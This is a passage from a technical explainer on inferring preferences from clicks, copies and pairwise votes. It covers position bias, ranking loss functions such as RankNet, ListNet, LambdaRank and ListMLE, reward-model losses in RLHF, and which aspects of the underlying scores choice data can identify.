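| Low | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.620 |

Clicks did better on common queries and model labels did better on the rest. The two exceptions were on Sogou, where clicks did better for the top result on rare queries and model labels did better over the top five results on common ones. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the search engine already returns mostly relevant pages for common queries, and clicks show which of those pages people find authoritative or well made. Rare queries get few clicks, they argue, so a model that checks whether a page matches the words of the query helps more. Training on both sources, weighted according to how common the query was, gave better results than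 either alone.

The comparison favors the language model in one respect, because the model followed the same guidelines as the human annotators whose labels served as the test, while users clicked for their own reasons. If clicks reflected something people wanted that the guidelines didn't mention, the test wouldn't measure it. The model's labels may also have some position bias, since it read the documents in the order the search engine originally showed them.

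Click logs also usually contain only the top ten results, so a model trained on them gets few examples of plainly irrelevant documents. Reweighting cannot fix this. Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents to the test set and found that the model trained on language-model labels was better at telling them apart from relevant ones. They checked each irrelevant document by hand and used only ten, so this result is preliminary.

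### Replies that nobody copied

Chatbot logs are different because a person reads one reply and may copy it, share it or do nothing. Most people do nothing most of the time, even when they like the reply. If we treated every uncopied reply as a failure, we'd teach a reward model to penalize many good answers.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method, ImplicitRM, that treats a copy as the product of two hidden events:

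$$Y = Y^* \cdot T.$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the person likes the reply, and $T$ is 1 if they are inclined to act on it. They copy the reply ($Y = 1$) only if both are 1. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy friendly conversation, even when they enjoyed it. So the chance of acting varies between replies, much as the examination probability varies with position.

Replies fall into four groups, depending on whether the person likes the reply and whether they are disposed to act. Suppose the model currently estimates an 80% chance that the person likes a reply and a 25% chance that they are disposed to act.

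| Group | Copied? | Probability | Probability if the reply went uncopied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, acts | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| Dislikes it, would have acted | No | 5% | 6.25% |
| Likes it, does not act | No | 60% | 75% |
| Dislikes it, would not have acted | No | 15% | 18.75% |

An uncopied reply of this kind is more likely to be a good one than a bad one, so ImplicitRM trains on it as 75% of a positive example and 25% of a negative one. In general, if $p_i$ is the estimated chance that the person likes reply $i$ and $a_i$ is the chance that they are disposed to act, the loss for preferences is

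$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ q_i \log p_i + (1 - q_i)\log(1 - p_i) \Big], \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if copied} \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_i(1 - a_i)}{1 - p_i a_i} & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

A second loss of the same form, with $p_i$ and $a_i$ swapped, trains $a_i$. The published formula also adds a small constant for numerical stability. Both estimates come from small networks on top of a frozen language model. At each step, the method computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, then updates both networks while holding those probabilities fixed. After training, the network for $p_i$ serves as the reward model.

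The proof shows that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but they can only be correct if the model already has the right $p_i$ and $a_i$. A copy rate of 20% could come from an 80% chance of liking the reply and a 25% chance of acting, or the other way round. The position-based model can use the fact that attention depends on position and relevance on content. ImplicitRM estimates both quantities from the same prompt and reply, and its two losses are symmetric, so nothing in them determines which network learns liking and which learns acting.

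ImplicitRM did well in experiments on three datasets with explicit ratings (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF). The researchers hid some of the ratings to imitate missing feedback, then tested how well each method predicted the true ratings. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
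|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all uncopied replies as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best rival method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On two of the datasets, a rival had a smaller average absolute error. Both parts of the method mattered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, $R^2$ fell to 0.68 when the researchers ruled out liked but uncopied replies, and to 0.65 when they stopped the model from learning how likely people were to act. They also used the reward models to train language models to be safer. With a Qwen2.5 model, an AI judge rated 84% of responses to the HarmBench safety test as safe under the simplest method, 91% under the best rival and 93% under ImplicitRM.

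The researchers simulated the feedback in these experiments rather than recording what real users copied. They gave each reply a chance of action that depended on whether its true rating was good or bad, then hid or revealed positive labels at random to reach a chosen share. This procedure violates the proof's assumption that liking and acting are independent for a given prompt and reply. It also doesn't account for the type of prompt, although the contrast between factual questions and casual conversation was a main reason to model action. The results show that the method copes well with missing positive labels, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle the uneven habits of real users.

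ImplicitRM also assumes that users approve of every reply they copy. The paper acknowledges that accidental clicks break this assumption. Even a deliberate copy shows only that the reply was useful to the user at that moment, not that it serves their longer-term interests.

### Assuming the wrong options

Both methods can fail if the developer is wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which looks at robots that infer a person's goals from that person's choices. The robot might assume options the person did not have, or leave out some that they did. Some of these mistakes made no difference on average, while others led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

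Our slate can produce the same reversal. Suppose a phone screen has room for only A and B, nobody scrolls, and people pick B two times out of three. If the log lists all four replies as options, fitting a multinomial logit model pushes C's score as low as it can go because nobody picks C, although C is the best reply. With the correct option set, which contains only A and B, the same picks show that B beats A by 2 to 1 and give no information about C.

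The developer can also forget that people are free to pick nothing. If clicks are independent, the click rates in the first table mean that about 72% of showings would end without one. Developers often drop such cases, as Yu and colleagues did when they kept only queries with at least one click. The remaining data can still show which candidate is better within a slate, but not that some slates contained nothing worth picking. One remedy is to treat leaving as another candidate with its own score.

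### Asking people to compare

A developer who asks someone to compare two responses shows them both and can randomize the order. This helps a great deal, but people still respond to position.

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The order was random, but users picked the top completion 86% of the time.

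Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, so Chi and colleagues doubt that people press Tab out of habit. Six seconds is long enough to read a short completion, but users may not have read both. They may have read the first and accepted it because it was good enough, as people do with search results.

We can add position to the Bradley-Terry model as a fixed bonus $\delta$ for the top response:

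$$P(\text{top wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{top}} - r_{\text{bottom}} + \delta)}}.$$

If two completions are equally good, a win rate of 86% for the top one means that $\delta$ is about 1.8, which multiplies that completion's odds of winning by six. C should beat B 67% of the time, but with this bonus it wins 92% of the time when it is on top and 25% when it is below. When the order is random, C wins about 59% of the time.

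Randomization therefore keeps C ahead of B but makes the gap look smaller than it is. Establishing from the overall win rate that C is ahead also takes roughly four times as many votes. Including $\delta$ in the model restores the full gap. Copilot Arena logs each completion's position, so its data would allow this, but its leaderboard formula has no $\delta$ term.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for position in part of its analysis. Users of DSArena upload a dataset and a question, and two AI models each produce a complete analysis. The site randomly assigns the analyses to positions A and B and hides the models' names until the user votes. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. When they estimated which features of a report are associated with winning, they added a constant for any remaining preference for position A. They don't report the constant's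 size, and their leaderboard, like Copilot Arena's, doesn't include one.

Attention is also a problem within a single long response. The PDF reports on DSArena average 13 pages, and few people will check every calculation. In a sample of 500 comparisons, users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for three language-model judges. In 37 cases, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 41% of these cases, and the judges did so in 68% to 78%. Since the judges also decided which report was more correct, this doesn't prove that users were wrong, but it fits the idea that people vote based on what they can take in quickly.

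Language-model judges also have a position bias. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) showed 13 automated judges pairs of code responses in both orders, including pairs from Copilot Arena. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the programmer's choice 68% of the time when it gave the same verdict in both orders, but only 56% of the time across all pairs. For some judges trained specifically for evaluation, the gap was more than 40 percentage points. The two reward models in the study had no gap, because their scores do not depend on the order of the responses. For the other judges, a developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard any verdict that changes, which doubles the number of queries. That check is harder with people, who may remember their first answer.

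## Loss functions for training a ranking model

Fitting a choice model to logged selections requires a loss function, a formula whose value is higher when the scores fit the log worse. Most of the losses below are the negative logarithm of a probability from one of the choice models. During training, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each candidate's score increases. It then adjusts the network to push each score in the direction that lowers the loss.

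The losses differ in the labels they need and in the mistakes they penalize most. When the model is trained on logged clicks, all of them also need a correction for the position in which each option was shown.

### One candidate at a time

A pointwise loss treats each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question: did the person pick it? Let $c_i$ be 1 if they did and 0 if not, and let $q_i = 1/(1+e^{-r_i})$ be the predicted chance of a pick. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

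$$\ell = -c_i \log q_i - (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = q_i - c_i.$$

If all four replies start with a score of 0, every $q_i$ is 0.5. Selecting C then raises C's score by 0.5 and lowers each of the others by 0.5.

The pointwise loss suits a thumbs-up button, where people judge one reply at a time. When replies compete, how often people pick a reply also depends on its rivals. Suppose people see only the pairs B–C, C–D and D–A, equally often. B, the second-best reply, wins a third of the time because it only faces C, the best. A wins half the time because it only faces D. With a separate score for each reply, the pointwise loss ranks them C, A, D, B. A loss that compares the replies within each pair gets the order right. Hu and colleagues note that such losses usually rank search results better than pointwise ones, since the goal is to order documents rather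 than to judge each one.

### Pairs of candidates

Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a family of ranking methods from Microsoft that starts with pairs. If a person prefers candidate $i$ to candidate $j$, the RankNet loss is

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\big) = -\log p_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = -(1 - p_{ij}) = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_j},$$

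where $p_{ij}$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$. Burges includes an extra constant that sets how steeply the probability rises with the score gap. With that constant at 1, minimizing the loss is the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

The gradient of the pairwise logistic loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong result. When the two scores are equal, the loss is still $\log 2$, so training keeps pushing them apart. The push on each score from one pair never exceeds 1, even when the scores are badly wrong, and this limits the damage from a mistaken label. The method needs only a list of pairs, without grades for the candidates, and the pairs can contradict each other.

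Selecting C gives three pairs. If all the scores start equal, each pair pushes C's score up by 0.5 and the other candidate's down by 0.5, so C's score rises by 1.5 in total. The first version of RankNet updated the network after every pair. Burges and his colleagues then realized they could add up the pushes on each candidate and update once per query, which cut the training time from nearly quadratic in the number of candidates to nearly linear.

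### The whole slate at once

The multinomial logit model leads to a loss that uses the whole slate. If the person picks candidate $b$,

$$\ell = -\log P_b, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = P_i - \mathbf{1}[i = b],$$

where the last term is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. Machine learning researchers call the formula for $P_i$ the softmax. From equal scores, a selection of C pushes C up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. These are exactly half the pairwise pushes, so the two losses start out in the same direction.

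The softmax and pairwise losses behave differently once the scores differ. Suppose the model has wrongly given B a weight of 100, while A, C and D have their true weights of 1, 4 and 1. When someone picks C, the softmax loss puts nearly all of the correction on B, the strongest rival, pushing its score down by 0.94 and those of A and D by only 0.01 each. The pairwise loss pushes B's score down by 0.96 and those of A and D by 0.20 each.

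Cao, Qin and colleagues introduced a more general version, ListNet, in *Learning to Rank* (2007). It accepts a nonnegative label $y_i$ for every candidate and turns the labels into target shares. In the form that Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, analyze, the loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_i \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j} \log P_i.$$

When someone picks a single option, the softmax loss is the same as the multinomial logit loss. If someone clicks both B and C, each gets a target of one half. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* lists the softmax loss among the most popular losses for neural ranking models.

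### Full rankings

When people rank every candidate, the Plackett-Luce model supplies the loss. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, call it ListMLE:

$$\ell = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}},$$

with the candidates numbered from best to worst. Each term is the softmax loss for one stage of the ranking, so a candidate's gradient is the sum of its softmax gradients over all the stages in which it takes part.

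For the ranking C, B, A, D and equal starting scores, C's score goes up by 0.75 and B's by 0.42, while A's goes down by 0.08 and D's by 1.08. D's score changes most, as D loses at all three stages. ListMLE gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, which is wasteful if users read only the first few results.

Thekumparampil and colleagues use this loss and find that they need fewer rankings when each one covers more candidates. For a top-$k$ ranking, the loss sums only the first $k$ terms, and when $k = 1$ it reduces to the softmax loss.

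### NDCG and the top of the list

Search engineers usually judge a ranking by its normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG, or nDCG). Suppose the candidate in position $k$ has relevance label $l_k$, often a grade from 0 to 4. Then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2^{l_k} - 1}{\log_2(1 + k)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

The numerator makes a grade of 4 worth 15 times as much as a grade of 1. The denominator gives less weight to replies in lower positions. If C has a label of 1 and the other replies have labels of 0, NDCG is 1 when C comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.50 when it comes third and 0.43 when it comes last.

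NDCG depends only on the order of the options, so its gradient is zero except where the order changes, and gradient descent can't maximize it directly. If C ranks third, raising its score doesn't change NDCG until C overtakes B, when NDCG jumps from 0.50 to 0.63.

Reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't always improve the ranking either. In an example from Burges, the top result of a long list drops three places and the lowest relevant result climbs five, which reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 13 to 11. But if the only two relevant results start in positions 1 and 15, they end up in positions 4 and 10, and NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

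LambdaRank keeps the pairwise gradient but multiplies it by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two candidates:

$$\text{push on the pair} = (1 - p_{ij}) \times |\Delta \text{NDCG}_{ij}|.$$

Suppose the four scores are almost equal, the current order is A, B, C, D, and someone picks C. Swapping C with A would change NDCG by 0.50, swapping it with B by 0.13, and swapping it with D by 0.07. Because the scores are so close, the other options each go down by about half of these amounts, A by 0.25, B by 0.07 and D by 0.03. C goes up by the total, 0.35, most of which comes from its comparison with A, the option in first place.

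Burges and his colleagues specified these pushes directly, without starting from a loss. To check that training has reached a maximum of NDCG, Burges suggests changing the trained model's parameters slightly in random directions. If NDCG falls in all of 459 directions, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) later showed that LambdaRank does minimize a well-defined loss. The paper also used its framework to design losses more clearly tied to particular metrics, which improved on earlier methods on three public datasets. LambdaMART, the version of LambdaRank that uses decision trees, was part of the winning entry in one track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition.

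The softmax loss also favors the top of the list, although nothing in its formula mentions position. Bruch and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Every candidate $i$ that outranks C has $e^{r_i - r_C} > 1$, so

$$\text{rank of C} \le \sum_i e^{r_i - r_C} = \frac{1}{P_C}.$$

If the model gives a candidate more than a 50% chance of being chosen, that candidate must rank first. A low softmax loss therefore guarantees a high position for the chosen candidate. The guarantee extends to NDCG when labels are either relevant or not relevant, but not when they are grades.

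Bruch and colleagues' experiments fit this result. On the Web30K search benchmark, LambdaMART's NDCG over the top five results was 5.3% higher than ListNet's with graded labels, but only 3.1% higher when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant. On Yahoo's data, the lead shrank from 1.7% to 0.7%. LambdaMART still won every comparison, but ListNet's softmax loss takes less computation and is easier to combine with inverse propensity weights, so they recommend it for click logs.

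### What a single winner can support

The table collects the pushes on the four scores, starting from equal scores in the order A, B, C, D.

| Loss | Label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise cross-entropy | picked or not | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pairwise logistic (RankNet) | C over each rival | −0.50 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Softmax (ListNet) | C | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
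| LambdaRank | C relevant, others not | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.35 | −0.03 |
| ListMLE | C, B, A, D | −0.08 | +0.42 | +0.75 | −1.08 |

The first four losses can be trained on labels that identify only the winner. LambdaRank gives the losers different gradients based on their current positions in the model's ranking, but the label doesn't order them. ListMLE requires labels that also rank the losers.

A developer who wants to use ListMLE on selections might fill in the missing places with the on-screen order, so that a selection of C becomes the ranking C, A, B, D. Of 800 people, 100 pick A, 200 pick B, and 500 pick C or D. The filled-in rankings put A above B for all 500, so A ranks above B in 600 of the 800 rankings, although B has twice A's appeal. Filling in the places at random does less harm, but it still shrinks the ratio of C to A from 4:1 to 2.2:1.

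If people choose by multinomial logit and the network is flexible enough, the pairwise and softmax losses are both minimized at the true differences between scores, so either can recover the choice probabilities as well as the order. The NDCG weights don't change this when each selection has a single winner, because a pair gets the same weight whichever option the person picked. The choice of loss matters most when the network can't fit every selection. The pairwise loss then roughly minimizes the number of wrongly ordered pairs, while LambdaRank reduces mistakes near the top at the expense of more near the bottom.

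### Splitting choices into pairs

Statisticians use the term "rank breaking" for converting selections or rankings into pairs. Some methods preserve the appeal weights, and others distort them.

Under multinomial logit, a Bradley-Terry model finds the right scores when it is fitted to pairs of the winner with every other candidate. Of the 800 people, the 400 who pick C each add a win for C over A, and the 100 who pick A each add a win for A over C. People who pick B or D add nothing to this comparison. The count is 400 to 100, or 4:1, which is the true ratio of the weights. In general, with $N$ people and weights that add up to $W$, candidate $i$ beats $j$ $N w_i / W$ times and loses $N w_j / W$ times. The ratio of wins to losses is always $w_i / w_j$, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

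Using every pair in a full ranking is safe for the same reason, since Plackett-Luce builds the ranking from a series of such picks.

Using only pairs of neighbors in the ranking gives the wrong answer, even though it avoids pairs that seem redundant. The table shows how 105 people would rank A, B and C on average under Plackett-Luce.

| Ranking | People | Are C and A neighbors? |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 40 | No |
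| B, C, A | 24 | Yes, C ahead |
| C, A, B | 20 | Yes, C ahead |
| A, C, B | 10 | Yes, A ahead |
| B, A, C | 6 | Yes, A ahead |
| A, B, C | 5 | No |

Over all the rankings, C is ahead of A 84 times and behind 21 times, a ratio of 4:1. If we count only neighbors, C is ahead 44 times and behind 16 times, a ratio of 2.75:1. The ratio is lower because counting only neighbors drops the rankings in which B comes between C and A, and C leads in most of those. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

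If the developer needs only the order, using all the pairs is safe under weaker assumptions. As long as each candidate's noise is independent and has the same distribution, the better of two candidates ranks higher more than half the time. Alovisetti and colleagues use this to recover an order from full rankings. They also show that learning from winners alone is harder, because the number of selections needed depends on how rarely the least popular candidate wins.

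Even when the split is safe, pairs from one slate are not independent observations. Six independent comparisons among four replies could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. If someone ranked C above B and B above A, the pair C over A adds no information. When someone selects one of four replies, the three resulting pairs come from a single decision. If they chose C because they misread it, all three pairs are wrong. For four equally good replies, treating these three pairs as independent underestimates the variance of the estimated scores by half. The estimates still approach the right values, but the developer will be too confident in them.

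### When minimizing the loss gives the wrong order

A loss is consistent for a goal if minimizing it achieves the goal, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Xia and colleagues prove that ListMLE and ListNet are consistent for predicting a person's exact ranking. They assume that people mostly agree on an order, meaning that swapping two neighbors in the best ranking always makes a ranking less likely. Plackett-Luce meets this condition whenever the weights differ. The goal is strict, since a model that swaps the last two candidates fails as completely as one that puts the best candidate last.

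One reason to prefer ListMLE to ListNet is that ListNet's loss is lowest at a particular score gap, which the labels determine. If the model separates two correctly ordered candidates by more than that, the loss rises again. This is a drawback for a developer who needs only the order, but the gaps have to be right if the model must reproduce choice probabilities.

Pairwise losses have weaker guarantees. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan prove that many common losses are inconsistent, even when there is little noise in people's preferences. Their slides, *Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), outline a case with three items, which we can fill in with numbers:

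| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| C against B | C wins 200 of 200 |
| C against A | C wins 3,000 of 4,000 |
| B against A | B wins 1,000 of 1,000 |

The majority in each pairwise comparison supports the order C, B, A. But the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when B's score is 0.62 above C's, so the trained model would put B first. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all these results, so the scores that minimize the loss are a compromise, in which C's 1,000 losses to A count for more than its 200 wins over B. Multiplying all the counts by a million would not change these scores.

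This problem doesn't arise when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, because one set of scores then fits every pair. Every loss in the earlier table except LambdaRank is convex in the scores, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. But for some ranking metrics, including average precision, no convex loss is consistent. In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan point out that the methods that do have guarantees require each person to rank every item, which people rarely do.

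### The same losses in RLHF

Researchers who built reward models for language models adopted these losses almost unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues used the softmax loss on their labelers' picks from four responses, although their paper prints the formula without its minus sign. They made only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The labels were also noisy. On sentiment and one of the summarization tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

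For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of $K$ responses and used the pairwise loss on every pair:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log p_{ij},$$

where the sum covers all pairs in which the labeler ranked response $i$ above response $j$. Under Plackett-Luce, this loss and ListMLE would recover the same scores.

The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs because pairs from the same ranking overlap. Each response appears in $K - 1$ pairs, so with nine responses, a single pass through the shuffled pairs updates the model on each response eight times. Keeping each ranking in one batch combines these into a single update, and the reward model processes each response only once. Burges and his colleagues had found the same reduction in computation for RankNet.

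The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without this division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Since the labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, a better loss could not have raised these figures by much. The loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, so the team shifted them until the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

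### Reward models since 2025

The pairwise loss is still standard, but recent work tries to get more information out of each comparison.

A label that C beat A doesn't show whether the labeler strongly preferred C or nearly chose A. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add this information by ranking the comparisons themselves. They sort a group of comparisons by some sign of how strong each preference was, such as how quickly the labeler answered. Since some people read faster than others, they compare response times only within groups, for example among answers from the same labeler. They then apply the Plackett-Luce model, with each comparison's score gap in place of a candidate's score. If $d_k$ is the winner's score minus the loser's in the $k$-th strongest of $m$ comparisons, the probability of the observed order is

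$$\prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{d_k}}{1 + \sum_{j=k}^{m} e^{d_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which is always ranked last. Including it pushes the real gaps to be positive, so that winners score above losers. With only one real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose a labeler picks C over A quickly and B over A more slowly. The true gaps are 1.39 and 0.69, so the formula gives this order a probability of $4/7 \times 2/3$, or 38%. If the speeds were reversed, the probability would be $2/7 \times 4/5$, or 23%. The difference in speed is therefore evidence that C beats A by more than B does, even though the labeler never compared C with B.

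In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the standard loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of language-model responses. The researchers used several signs of preference strength and evaluated the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with the standard loss |
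|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Annotator called the preference "clear" rather than "slight" | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Fast response | No improvement |

Response time may have failed because annotators also had to answer extra questions about each pair, which made the timing less precise. Agreement worked best, but it requires several judgments of every pair, and many projects collect only one. Some of the benefit on MultiPref's own test set didn't come from information about preference strength, since even random rankings of the comparisons beat the standard loss there. The researchers haven't yet used these reward models to train a language model at scale. In small experiments with simulated robots and driving, the resulting policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

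*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A pairwise loss compares responses only with each other, so a high score doesn't show that a response is good enough to use. The paper's model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_r(s'),$$

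where $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities that each response deserves rating $s$. If C is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 4, and A a 2 or a 3, C gets the higher rating in three of the four combinations, so the formula gives 75%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability.

Comparisons alone still don't determine what a rating of 3 means. The researchers therefore added labels of good, normal or bad to some responses and trained the model to rate those responses within the matching part of the scale. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks without these labels and 68.9% with them. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss averaged 64.3%, but it started from a different language model, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

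## What choices reveal about the scores behind them

More data makes estimated scores more precise, but even unlimited data would leave some facts about the scores unknown. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it. We assume here that everyone who chooses has the same tastes, follows the same choice model and reads every candidate. Populations with mixed tastes raise further problems.

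### The level and scale of the scores

Add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every reply to request $x$. Under multinomial logit, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)+c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The same is true of any random utility model, because adding one amount to every total doesn't change which total is highest.

The constant can differ from one question to the next. People's picks among four replies to a second question could split the same way as they did for A, B, C and D, even if the best reply to the first question is excellent and the best reply to the second is barely usable. So if a trained model gives C a score of 1.39 and the second question's winner a score of 5, those scores don't show which answer is better.

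Fang and colleagues list two common conventions for fixing the overall level of the scores: set one candidate's score to zero, or make the scores add up to zero. Either convention selects one set of scores from many equivalent ones without adding information. Recording when people pick nothing does add information, because leaving then acts as a candidate on every slate. But this makes scores comparable across requests only if leaving is equally attractive each time, and it may not be, since someone with an urgent question may accept a worse answer rather than leave.

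The scale of the scores is also unknown. Let the noise have a size $s$, so that each total is $r_i + s\varepsilon_i$. Dividing every total by $s$ doesn't change the winner, so the choices depend only on the ratio of scores to noise:

$$P(\text{C beats A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_C - r_A)/s}}.$$

A win rate of 80% could mean a gap of 1.39 with $s = 1$ or a gap of 2.77 with $s = 2$. Developers normally set $s$ to 1, which means they measure scores in units of noise. If labelers judge medical answers less consistently than recipes, the learned gaps between medical answers will be smaller, even if the labelers care just as much about those answers.

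Noise also makes the gaps between scores measurable. A perfectly consistent person would pick C over B every time, whether C was slightly or far better. When a person is inconsistent, how often each reply wins shows how large the gaps are relative to the noise, but calculating the gaps depends on the noise's distribution. Suppose C beats A 80% of the time and another reply beats A 99% of the time. The other reply's lead over A is 3.3 times C's lead if the noise is Gumbel, but only 2.8 times if it is normal. Kaufmann and colleagues use another source of evidence about gaps, rankings of comparisons by strength. Under suitable assumptions, these rankings identify the scores up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

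### Links between candidates

People also have to compare the right candidates. The comparison graph has a dot for each candidate and a line between any two that people have compared. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never a reply from one pair with a reply from the other. B beats A 67% of the time, and C beats D 80% of the time. These results fit scores of 0 for A, 0.69 for B, $t$ for D and $t + 1.39$ for C, whatever the value of $t$. C is the best reply if $t$ is 0, but B is the best if $t$ is −2. More comparisons of the same two pairs would never show whether B or C is better, but comparing B with C would.

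If the graph is connected, meaning a path of lines joins any two candidates, Bradley-Terry data identify all the score differences. For example, the difference between C and A is the difference between C and B plus the difference between B and A. A single slate of four candidates links all four.

A limited dataset must meet a stricter condition, which Fang and colleagues credit to Ford (1957). The best-fitting scores are finite only if, however we divide the candidates into two groups, some candidate in each group has beaten one in the other. Suppose C is compared only with A, ten times, and wins every time. This would happen about 11% of the time if C's true win rate against A were 80%. The loss then keeps falling as C's score rises, however high it goes. Developers can prevent this by penalizing large scores, but the size of C's score then depends partly on the penalty.

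Comparison graphs in RLHF are usually far from connected. Each response answers one prompt, and many responses appear in only one comparison, so the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts. Reward models still work because they compute every score from the text with one shared function, instead of learning a separate score for each response. Comparisons under one prompt therefore affect the scores under all the others.

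The comparisons constrain this function only where the compared responses differ. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's accuracy and its length. If the two responses in every pair are equally long, the length terms cancel, and any weight on length fits the choices equally well. The model will still score a response ten times as long, but the effect of length on that score will come from the model's design and training procedure rather than from people's choices. The model extrapolates in this way whenever it scores a response unlike any that people compared.

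Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a measure they call the connectivity degree:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,\,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two responses in a pair. The denominator measures how much the functions differ on test responses to the same prompt. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still rank the test responses differently.

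Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Score gap (margin) | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

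The first two datasets focus on safety, and the models trained on them did worse than the SHP model despite having larger score gaps. Connectivity would explain this, but not why UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy with lower connectivity than SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute that result to UltraFeedback's larger gaps, because a given error in the scores is less likely to reverse a large gap. Four datasets are too few to determine how much each factor matters.

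### Rewards earned over several steps

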